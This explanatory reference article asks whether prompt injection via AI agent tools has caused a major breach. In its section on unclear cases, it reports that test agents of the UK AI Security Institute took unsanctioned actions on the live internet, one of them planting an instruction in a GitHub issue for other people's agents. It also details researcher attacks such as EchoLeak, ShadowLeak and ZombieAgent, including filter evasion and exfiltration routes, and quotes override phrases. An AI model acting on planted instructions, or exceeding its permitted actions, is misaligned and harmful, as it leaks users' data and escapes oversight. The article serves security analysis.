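# Security breaches through AI agent tools, and whether prompt injection has caused a major one

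## Background: agents, connectors, prompt injection and what would count as a major breach

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, edit a code repository or look up a customer record. Connectors, also called tool integrations, let an agent read from or act in another service. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text where the agent will come across it, and the agent follows the text as an instruction, against the interest of its user or the company that runs it. Researchers have demonstrated the attack many times. Whether it has caused a major security breach is harder to answer, and depends partly on what counts as injection and what counts as major.

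Many connectors now follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, 2026). The project's introduction compares it to a USB-C port, a single plug shape that works with many devices. A company that wants agents to reach its service sets up an "MCP server", which offers a list of tools. When a new version came out in July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated installs inflate this number, so it is a better guide to how many developers build on MCP than to how many people use it.

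### How an agent acts through a connector

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes in its developer guide how a model uses a server's tools. The program that hosts the model fetches the list of tools from the server and gives it to the model along with the user's request. The model can then write a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The host program sends the call to the server, and the result goes into the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next output. The model may then answer the user or write another call, so one request can lead to many calls.

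A connector needs the user's permission to access their data in another service. The user signs in once and grants access, and the connector then uses an OAuth token, a stored key that lets one service act in another on the user's behalf without the password. Each token carries "scopes", or named permissions, which can allow more than the tools that rely on them do. OpenAI lists six tools for its Gmail connector, all of which only look things up, yet five of them need a scope called gmail.modify. An agent using that connector can therefore only read, but someone who stole the token would not be limited to the six tools.

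In an invented example, Dana manages accounts at a small wholesaler and uses an assistant with one tool for reading mail and another for sending it. An attacker who knows only her email address sends her a message about a late delivery. Near the end, in a paragraph Dana will probably skim past, the attacker instructs any assistant working in the mailbox to forward the latest message with bank details to a "reconciliation" address, and adds that the summary need not mention this.

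Dana asks for a summary of this morning's mail. The model calls the reading tool, the connector presents her token, and the mail service returns eleven messages. Their text, including the attacker's paragraph, enters the context right after her request. The model may then call the reading tool again to find the bank details, and call the sending tool with the attacker's address filled in. If it does, the mail service checks the token, which is valid, and sends the message. Dana receives the summary she asked for. Nobody guessed her password or ran malicious code on her laptop, and the mail service's records show an email sent from her account with her permission.

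The attack can fail at several points. The model may ignore the paragraph. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu write that most of the attacks they know of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. They also reproduce an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025, which reads like a dull note about a restructuring and tells the assistant that it has "full authorization". In testing, it worked half the time.

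The host program may also require Dana's approval before sending the message. OpenAI's developer tools require approval by default before any data goes to a connector, though a developer can switch this off. It is doubtful how much protection approval gives. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a collection on his weblog, Simon Willison describes a test that Anthropic published in August 2026. Each of 1,053 paid developers met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was promoting its own automatic checker, which it said would have blocked 89% of those actions. The figure is still plausible, since people who approve dozens of requests in an afternoon are likely to stop checking each one.

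### Why the model has no firm line between data and instructions

Dana's case is possible because the stranger's email and her request end up in the same context. Older software had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data so that the database cannot run the data as a command.

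No such cure carries over to prompt injection, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He warned in the same post that a wave of breaches may follow. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far, and it has no separate input for commands. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the user's request and the attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens".

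Developers wrap different parts of the context in markers that show who is speaking, and they train models to give some speakers priority over others. This makes prompt injection less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. A 2026 study by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, reported by Willison, found that models rely more on a passage's style than on the markers around it. When the researchers rewrote attack texts to sound less like what a given marker normally contains, average success fell from 61% to 10%, although both versions meant the same to a human reader. Rewriting incoming text before the model sees it could therefore help, but without that step the attacker chooses the style. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI said prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" and compared it to scams.

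Dana's assistant became what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program with privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them on his behalf. The attacker has no right to send Dana's mail, but her assistant does, so he gets the assistant to send it. Engineers can usually repair a classical confused deputy, but David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, Dana's assistant would lose the sending tool as soon as it opened a stranger's email. It would also be less useful, which helps explain why products do not all work this way.

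Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for a problem in MCP servers that stand between a user and another company's service. An attacker with stolen authorization codes can obtain access tokens without the user's consent. A report of a "confused deputy" in an MCP server therefore need not involve any planted text.

### Indirect injection, direct injection and jailbreaks

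Dana's attacker used *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker's text arrives inside content that the agent reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They wrote that people had until then assumed the attacker was the person typing. They compared processing untrusted text to running arbitrary code, and they already described personal assistants that read emails containing instructions and follow them by opening private data and sending emails.

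In *direct* injection, the attacker types the instructions into the model, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions and print them out. The victim is the shop. A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to make a model break its rules, usually illustrated by a request for a napalm recipe. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term "injection" only for text from a third party, "not the user nor the AI".

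Willison coined "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. By March 2024 he was complaining that people used the term when they meant jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). He worried that developers who thought it meant an embarrassing chatbot answer would decide it was somebody else's problem. According to Pillar Security, a vendor in this field, two standard references also class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection: the OWASP list of top risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A count of prompt injection incidents that follows either reference can therefore include many events in which no third party attacked anyone.

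Some events fit none of these terms well. Around the end of May 2026, reports appeared that hackers had taken over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to new email addresses, which it had the power to do. This is a clear case of a confused deputy, but the hackers planted nothing and didn't need to override anything, and Willison thought it hardly qualified as prompt injection.

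### The lethal trifecta

Planted text can lead to theft when an agent has three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out (Willison, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, June 2025). Dana's assistant has all three through one mailbox, because her messages are private, any stranger can write to her, and the sending tool can reach people outside. Without the sending tool or a substitute for it, planted text might still fool the model, but the model could not send out the bank details.

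An agent can also leak data through channels that are easy to overlook. In an example from OpenAI, a web page contains instructions for the model to look up a customer in the company's customer database and put the customer's email address into a web link. When the agent fetches the link, the address goes to the attacker's server, even though the database tool can only read. Loading an image or showing the user a link to click can have the same effect.

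Checking each tool separately will miss the danger, because it comes from the combination. Willison criticizes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources, and no vendor is responsible for the mixture. The MCP specification requires a host program to obtain the user's explicit consent before it invokes any tool, but according to the same document the protocol cannot enforce this, so enforcement falls to whoever builds the product. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, addresses the third condition by limiting the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. Planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers.

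The trifecta describes only data theft, but an agent that can delete files or pay invoices can do damage without leaking any private data. OpenAI's engineers therefore prefer the more general terms *source*, a way for an attacker to influence the system, and *sink*, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

### Five causes that reports run together

A headline about an "AI breach" may refer to any of the following.

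| Cause | What it would look like at Dana's firm |
|---|---|
| An injected instruction | The late-delivery email makes the assistant forward the bank details. |
| A stolen token | A thief copies the connector's stored key and downloads the mailbox himself. The agent plays no part. |
| A malicious or faulty connector | The software between the assistant and the mailbox copies messages to its maker, or shows them to the wrong customer. |
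| The agent's own error | The assistant sends the bank details to the wrong Dana. There is no attacker. |
| An attacker who uses AI as a tool | A criminal has a model write a convincing letter to Dana, or search the firm's server for flaws. |

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Training a model to resist planted text, for example, does nothing about a stolen key, which has to be replaced. Vendors make similar distinctions. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* warns administrators separately about prompt injection, model errors that destroy data and malicious MCP servers. From the outside, the causes can look alike. According to the MCP security document, a thief with a stolen token can make requests that "appear legitimate" to the service, as the forwarded email did in Dana's case.

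Some cases fit two rows. A malicious MCP server may hide instructions in the text it supplies, as OpenAI warns, in which case the connector delivers the injection. The classification depends on how the data got out. If the server copied data that passed through it, the connector was the cause, but if its text led the agent to fetch and send data it otherwise would not have touched, an injection took place.

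Another case that is hard to classify came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported that agents in its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in July 2026. One agent hid an instruction in a GitHub issue, a public bug report, meant for other people's coding agents to follow. This was a prompt injection by any definition, but no human attacker had ordered it. The institute knew of no resulting harm.

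An attacker can sometimes make an agent run hostile code without giving it malicious instructions. In August 2026, security researcher Johann Rehberger did this to Anthropic's coding agent by arranging the files in an archive so that a harmless-looking command loaded the wrong file. By his count, the attack worked 80% of the time. After a reader objected, Willison agreed that this was not classic prompt injection, since the agent had followed no malicious instruction, and called it a confused environment attack.

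### What would count as a major breach

Writers on the subject also mix up four stages of harm. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that someone could use. In January 2026 Willison described one in the mail program Superhuman, where a planted email could make the built-in assistant copy the content of dozens of other messages into an attacker's Google form. Superhuman fixed it, and his account mentions no victims. An *attempt* is any try at an attack, successful or not. Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to try to extract a secret from his assistant by email, and none of some 6,000 attempts succeeded. In a *compromise*, the attacker gains control of something, as happened to the coding tool Cline in February 2026. A *breach* means that other people have lost data, money or control of their systems as a result.

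There is no agreed threshold for a major breach. The test below is this reference's own, and a breach must meet all five parts to count as major.

- (a) An outside attacker acted without permission.
- (b) Prompt injection was a necessary link, a step without which the breach, as it happened, would not have happened.
- (c) The attack did real harm to others.
- (d) Losses came to more than $10 million, or the attacker took data from at least 100 organisations or 100,000 people.
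- (e) Public evidence supports each of the points above.

Part (a) excludes agents that go wrong unprompted and researchers who attack their own accounts. Part (b) can be met when injection is only one cause of the harm. If a planted sentence lets an attacker into a software project and the attacker then ships ordinary malware to its users, the injection was necessary and the harm to those users counts, even if the attacker might have found another way in. But a breach fails this part if the thief tried an injection and would have got the same data with the same stolen key regardless.

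The figures in (d) are round and somewhat arbitrary. They are meant to separate an event that would trouble a whole industry from a serious incident at one company. A looser test would give a different answer. Without (d), the Cline compromise becomes a candidate, and without (b), so do the thefts of tokens from AI integrations, some of which were large.

Part (e) is the most likely to exclude a real breach. Companies seldom publish the text that their agents read, and without it an outsider can rarely show that an instruction was the cause. A "no" under this test therefore means that nobody has publicly shown such a breach, though one may have occurred.

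## Researchers' demonstrations against products in use

Much of the public evidence on prompt injection comes from security researchers. They attack their own accounts in products that companies already use, tell the vendor, and usually publish once the vendor has fixed the flaw. A successful demonstration proves that someone could have abused the product in that way at that time. It also shows how each step of a real theft would lead to the next, and how much the attacker would need from the victim. It cannot count as a major breach under the test above, because the researchers take only their own data.

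### EchoLeak

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it searches her mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, and puts the relevant passages into the model's context. Only employees can use Copilot, but anybody can email an employee, and Copilot searches those emails too. Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, used this to build EchoLeak, an attack that could steal data without the victim clicking anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the steps.

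The attacker's email first had to pass a Microsoft filter that looks for injected instructions. The researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the filter let the email through. Copilot then had to retrieve the email, which it does only when a passage is relevant to the employee's question. So the researchers wrote one very long email with many sections, each headed with a subject that employees ask about, such as leave or onboarding, and repeated the instructions in every section. They didn't know how Copilot's search worked. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't say how often.

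The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive item in its context and add it to a web address. That item could come from the employee's chat history or from any document or email that Copilot had fetched. The attacker could not choose freely from the whole mailbox, because Copilot fetched only what the employee's questions brought up.

The researchers spent most of their effort on getting the data out. Copilot deletes links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. A link needs somebody to click on it, so they had Copilot write the address as an image, which a browser loads automatically. Microsoft had restricted the browser to images from a list of approved domains. One of these belonged to Teams, and a service there would fetch any address it received. The browser therefore sent the data to Microsoft, whose service passed it on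 to the attacker. The email also told its recipient never to refer to it, and Copilot left it out of the sources it cited.

Aim Labs reported the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished patching it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. Ravia writes that Microsoft had confirmed that no customer was affected.

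### The GitHub MCP server

Two weeks before EchoLeak became public, Invariant Labs, a security firm in Zurich, described an attack that did not rely on a software bug. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and its official MCP server lets an agent work in them. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a user owns several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, so the attacker files one that contains planted instructions.

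The owner then asks his agent, in this case Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's desktop program, to look at the open issues. The agent reads the planted one, opens the private repositories, and writes what it finds into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the Pacman project, where anyone can read it. The test exposed details of the user's private projects, his plan to move to South America and his salary.

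Every tool in this chain worked as GitHub designed it to. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server, and proposed a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session. There is therefore no fix date. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, akhilesharora, a developer who documents such attacks, found no CVE and no reply from GitHub, and noted that a user's later report reproducing the attack had gone stale without an official answer. GitHub seems never to have said whether anyone had tried the attack on a real developer.

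### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and writes a report, and users can connect it to their Gmail. In ShadowLeak, the security company Radware sent a test mailbox an email containing instructions that can be hidden from a reader in tiny or white-on-white type. When the user asked for research into the day's emails, the agent took an employee's name and address from another message and sent them to the attacker's server in a web request. EchoLeak needed the victim's browser to load an image, but in ShadowLeak OpenAI's servers sent the data, so security tools on an employer's network or laptops would have had nothing to detect.

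Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes the failed attempts that came before the working attack. The agent refused a plain instruction to send the data out, and refused again when the email presented this as the user's own wish. Radware got further by naming the agent's browsing tool and telling the agent to keep trying, as though the failures were network trouble. Even then, the agent sometimes opened the address without attaching the data. Finally, Radware had the agent encode the data first, supposedly for safety, so that the layer checking outgoing requests received a harmless-looking string. The model displayed part of its reasoning at the time, which the researchers used to adjust their attempts.

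After that, Radware reports, the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests, though it doesn't say how many tests it ran. OpenAI's engineers later reproduced an email that looks like a version of this one, mentioning a restructuring and "full authorization", and found that it worked half the time. Radware had several variants, which may explain the difference.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it found them, which should have ended leaks in which the model adds data to a link.

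By 26 September Radware had reported a way round this rule, an attack it called ZombieAgent. The new email supplied a ready-made address for every letter and digit, and the agent opened them unchanged, in the order that spelled out the stolen text. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attack could also outlast a single conversation. If the user uploaded a file from the attacker, instructions in it went into ChatGPT's memory, which carries over from chat to chat, and each later conversation began with the attacker's task. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using its memory once it had used a connector in a chat, but ChatGPT could still consult its memory first and use the connector afterwards.

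In another variant, the agent collected email addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same malicious email to each address. Bugcrowd, which receives such reports for OpenAI, reproduced Radware's findings on 30 September, but OpenAI fixed the problem only on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Radware published its findings in January 2026.

Radware does not name any victims in either case or report any statement from OpenAI about exploitation. However, the machine-written summary in OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) claims that incidents of data theft "had already occurred".

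### Copilot Studio and Agentforce

In April 2026 the start-up Capsule Security published ShareLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and PipeLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. Companies use both products to build their own agents, and Salesforce's software holds companies' records on customers and sales. In both attacks, the attacker filled in a form instead of sending an email.

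Many companies have a web form where potential customers, or "leads", enter their details, and an AI agent may then sort the entries or draft replies. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), a stranger without an account could type instructions into such a form, and an Agentforce agent would treat them as trusted and return lead records by email. In Copilot Studio, the attacker used a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites and documents, and the agent emailed customer data to the attacker. Companies can't easily block this kind of attack, because the forms are meant to accept text from strangers.

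Capsule told Microsoft about ShareLeak on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026 as CVE-2026-21520, with a severity score of 7.5. Claw Times (2026) also reports Capsule's finding that data could still get out after the patch. Salesforce replied that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required a person's approval by default before an agent acts by email. Microsoft marked its flaw "Not Exploited", according to the copy of its advisory in STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Salesforce's quoted reply did not address whether its flaw had been exploited.

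### ServiceNow's agents and ChatGPT's shared package store

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as tickets to the IT department. Its Now Assist agents can find and call on one another, and by default those published to the same channel form a team. Aaron Costello, then at the security firm AppOmni, created a user account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket containing planted instructions. When an administrator had a harmless ticket-sorting agent read the ticket, that agent called on a more powerful one, which copied the text of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket. This was possible because the agents ran with the administrator's privileges, another example of the confused deputy problem.

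In other tests, Costello had agents give a user the administrator's role and send records out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. AppOmni reports that when Costello contacted ServiceNow, the company confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this was "expected behavior" under the default settings and not a bug in the AI. That alarmed him more, since a company would have to know about the settings to change them. The attacker does need an account inside the company, so they would be a disloyal employee or someone who had taken over an employee's login.

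Check Point, another security firm, published a different kind of vulnerability in ChatGPT on 8 September 2026. ChatGPT runs code in containers, sealed environments that cannot directly reach the open internet or each other. But every container could contact the same internal package store to install software. A container could attach notes to items there, and a container working for a different account could read them. The researchers sent larger amounts of data by splitting it into chunks and reassembling them in the receiving container.

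In Check Point's test, a planted instruction told the victim's session to check a package store for a task. The session found one, read the victim's Gmail and left the result for the attacker's session to collect, while also answering the victim's ordinary question. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* compares the arrangement to a shared hallway. A small label reading "Talked to Gmail" appeared beside the answer, as Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) points out, but only after the agent had read the mail. OpenAI shut down the store.

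### What the victim had to do

Researchers call most of these attacks "zero-click", meaning that the victim does not have to open the attacker's message or click on anything in it. The victim still has to use the assistant, and their account has to be set up in a way that allows the attack.

| Demonstration | Settings it relied on | What the victim then did |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Copilot as Microsoft supplied it | Asked about a subject that the email covered |
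| GitHub MCP server | Access to public and private repositories at once; tool calls approved in advance | Asked the agent to look at open issues |
| ShadowLeak | Gmail connected to Deep Research; web search on | Asked for research into the day's emails |
| ZombieAgent | Gmail connected; for the lasting version, memory on | Asked for something that involved Gmail; for the lasting version, uploaded a file |
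| ShareLeak and PipeLeak | An agent that reads form entries and can send email | Let the agent handle new entries |
| ServiceNow | Agents grouped by default; tools that run without approval | Had an agent read the ticket, as an administrator |
| Check Point's channel | Gmail connected | Let in a planted prompt, shared chat or custom GPT, then sent an ordinary message |

EchoLeak depended least on what the victim did. Ravia believes that no administrator's setting could have prevented it, and an employee who uses Copilot for work will sooner or later ask about one of the subjects in a long enough email. ShadowLeak depended much more on the contents of the mailbox and the user's request. In Radware's test, the mailbox already contained a message with an employee's personal details, and the user asked the agent to check every source that could tell him about his "new employee process". The researchers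 wrote both the malicious email and the user's question, but a real attacker could write only the email and would have to send it to many people in the hope that some of them would ask a suitable question.

The GitHub demonstration relies on users no longer reading permission requests. Claude's desktop program asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, and an owner who read the requests would have seen his agent open private repositories for no reason. Invariant Labs states that many users choose "Always Allow", but gives no figure. This is easy to believe, since few developers refused a clearly dangerous command in a later test by Anthropic. heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* emphasizes the user's role, warning of a danger when people use the integration carelessly. That seems a little harsh, since the owner had only switched off the prompts and asked for a summary of bug reports.

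None of the demonstrations involved more than a handful of test accounts, so they don't show whether such an attack could reach 100 organisations. Because email costs almost nothing to send, an attacker using EchoLeak could have written to thousands of companies that use Copilot, though a mass mailing would also have given Microsoft many more chances to notice. Radware's press release on ZombieAgent (Radware, 2026) raises the prospect of a "worm-like" campaign inside organisations. Each new recipient would need to have connected their mailbox to ChatGPT and then ask it about their mail, so the attack could spread widely only in a company where most people had done so.

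### What "no evidence of exploitation" rests on

Microsoft made the firmest statement when it confirmed, according to Ravia, that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so once it knew the method, it could in principle have searched its records for image requests that passed through the Teams service to unfamiliar addresses. Ravia does not report how Microsoft checked or how far back its records went. The flaw had been open for an unknown time before it was reported, and it stayed open for about four months afterward.

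Other statements are weaker evidence. A researcher who finds a flaw and is "not aware" of any victims has no access to the vendor's logs or its customers' mailboxes. Repetition can also make one such statement look like several independent checks. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, reports that later analyses confirmed there was no exploitation in the wild, but the source it cites is Aim Labs, which found the flaw.

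The attacks would also have been hard to notice. EchoLeak kept the malicious email out of Copilot's cited sources, and ShadowLeak sent the data from OpenAI's servers. Victims would have had little reason to complain, so a vendor that relied on complaints would probably not have learned of the attacks.

The lack of named victims still carries some weight, because the firms that find these flaws sell protection against them and would gain from publicizing a real victim. None has named one for any of the cases above. Together with Microsoft's confirmation, this makes mass exploitation of EchoLeak before the patch unlikely. It is much weaker evidence that no spy or thief quietly used such a flaw against two or three targets.

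### Whether the finders exaggerate

The same commercial interest gives people a reason to distrust the reports. Capsule published ShareLeak and PipeLeak as it announced $7 million in funding, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). Invariant Labs recommended its own scanner, and Costello ended his article with the monitoring product he had built for AppOmni's customers. In Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), a Microsoft 365 specialist admits he is instinctively suspicious of such reports because he has seen so many overhyped ones.

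Some of the researchers' claims deserve suspicion. Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language-model application that adversaries could weaponize, but Willison (2025) saw it as an extended variant of a data theft that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis described a one-click flaw in Copilot's enterprise search as critical, but Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because the victim had to click (Expert Insights, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*, 2026).

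Headlines can exaggerate these demonstrations further. The headline of Ofonagoro (2026), *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session*, mentions attackers and a victim, but only Check Point's researchers and their test accounts were involved. Gulf News' *ChatGPT security flaw raises concerns over private data* did tell readers that the discovery did not mean attackers were secretly reading every account. Someone who reads only the headlines could easily conclude that several large breaches have already happened.

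But the flaws were real, and the best evidence is how the vendors responded, since they had no wish to find them. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score near the top of the scale. Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent before passing it on, and OpenAI changed its product in response to each of the three attacks on ChatGPT. The report that the Microsoft 365 specialist approached with suspicion but found sobering came from the security firm Zenity. In 2025, Zenity built a replica of a Copilot Studio agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made, sent it one email and received customer data in return. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months.

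A patch proves that an attack worked, but not that many customers had the settings it needed. This evidence is unavailable for the GitHub and ServiceNow findings, where the vendors had no bug to patch. A patch may also fix very little. In a post published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Zenity wrote that Microsoft's fix seemed mainly to make a filter recognise Zenity's own malicious text. Capsule broke into a Copilot Studio agent again a few months later.

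After the PipeLeak demonstration, Salesforce began requiring a person to approve its agents' outgoing emails. In September 2026 Zenity published SalesBleed, an attack that also began with a stranger's entry in a public lead form but did not need email. It sent out data, including company names and deal sizes, through DNS lookups, the requests computers make to find a web server's address. These evaded Salesforce's check on outgoing links. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* dates the fix to 18 August, about two months after the flaw was reported.

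On 3 December 2026, the team that discovered EchoLeak published three more attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. The team had been part of Aim Security, which Cato Networks bought in September 2025, and is now called Cato AI Labs. Like EchoLeak, each attack begins with an email. Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one presented as a routine business requirement. The data then left by routes that Microsoft had not blocked. Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched an image address for Copilot, a background service opened a link in a document Copilot had written, or Copilot ran code that bypassed the limits on its network access.

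Cato reported the Copilot flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Cato knew of no affected customers, though TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) used the word "campaign" in its headline.

Salesforce, OpenAI and Microsoft (for Microsoft 365 Copilot) each blocked one route for sending data out, but the researchers got malicious instructions in by much the same means as before and found another route out. This is to be expected if models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, because the routes out are then the part a vendor can repair. A history of quick patches is therefore weak reassurance about flaws nobody has reported yet. Cato's researchers had AI agents write and test the malicious emails, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click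 Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports, and criminals can do the same.

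## Injected instructions found on the open web, and how often they work in tests

Researchers carried out the attacks in the previous section using test accounts. Several groups have searched the public web to learn whether anyone else plants instructions for AI agents. They found thousands of instructions, most from website owners who wanted to annoy or repel AI programs. Very few were attempts to steal anything.

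### A scan of 1.2 billion pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the most detailed search, which covered about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half included 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

The researchers searched for phrases because having an AI model read that many pages would have cost too much. They collected known injection wordings from papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then swapped in alternatives, such as "commands" for "instructions". This gave them 3,963 phrases to search for.

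A matching phrase is weak evidence of an attack, because a tutorial about prompt injection contains the same words. The researchers found 27,860 matches in the archive, grouped those with the same wording and surroundings, and asked whether the text worked as an instruction to a machine or only quoted one. They opened representative pages in a browser and checked the remaining doubtful cases one by one. They accepted every match in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, because an ordinary header is unlikely to contain such a phrase.

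The researchers kept fewer than half of the matches, leaving 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. They then added cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. They had searched those two services only for injection phrases, so the added cases can't be used to estimate how common such text is.

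Much of this text is copied. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions by wording and found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. One template, which tells the model to return a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, almost always on only one page per host. A single operator or a default in shared software could well be responsible, so the number of hosts probably overstates how many people chose to plant instructions.

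### Who planted the text, and what it asks for

Site operators placed 80.6% of the instructions found in Common Crawl, often in a header that human visitors don't see. Another 17.6% came from people posting on someone else's platform, for example in job advertisements. The remaining 220 instructions, or 1.8%, were in comments and similar user contributions. These most closely match the GitHub demonstration, in which a stranger writes on a page that belongs to the victim, although a criminal can also run his own website.

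The researchers also worked out what each instruction was for. Some had more than one purpose, so the numbers below overlap.

| Purpose | Instructions | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the AI's output | 8,894 | Return a long list of random numbers |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Expose an AI visitor | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
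| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Obtain data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Of the 13 attempts to obtain data, nine asked for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and four asked for secrets. The largest group includes 157 instructions that tried to make the model run a command, such as deleting a database. The rest of that group mostly asked for nonsense. Khodayari and colleagues classify these requests as "offensive", although site owners who feed random numbers to programs copying their pages probably see it as self-defence. They conclude that most of this activity is a conflict between publishers and the companies that collect their text.

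The age of the instructions fits this reading. Among the pages for which the researchers found an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained the instruction, as we would expect if site owners had added a line and forgotten about it.

### Scams and vandalism

Google reported on a similar search in April 2026, also using Common Crawl. Its researchers looked for known phrases, had the Gemini model judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, and businesses trying to get AI assistants to recommend them. A few instructions aimed to steal data or delete the user's files, but these looked to Google like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The attack texts that security researchers had published in 2025 hardly appeared.

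Google reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but does not say how many there were. The rise shows growing interest, but without a count it is unclear how much danger there is.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more alarmed. It describes twelve cases from its own monitoring and writes that attackers are now "actively" weaponizing the technique. On one page, attackers instructed agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Others tried to make an agent buy running shoes, donate money, subscribe to a paid plan, delete a database or print the word "cabbage" five million times. The makers of a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount hid 24 versions of an instruction telling an automated advertising checker to approve the page, using invisible type, several languages and encoded text.

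Unit 42 grades these cases by what the instruction's author seems to want, because it can rarely see whether an instruction worked. It therefore rates a hidden "delete your database" comment on an obscure site as "critical". For the glasses page, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an advertising checker in use. Its percentages are hard to interpret because it publishes no total, and a security company's monitoring will pick up more hostile sites than a general archive does. Data destruction makes up 14.2% of Unit 42's cases, while attempts to run commands of any kind make up about 1% of Khodayari's.

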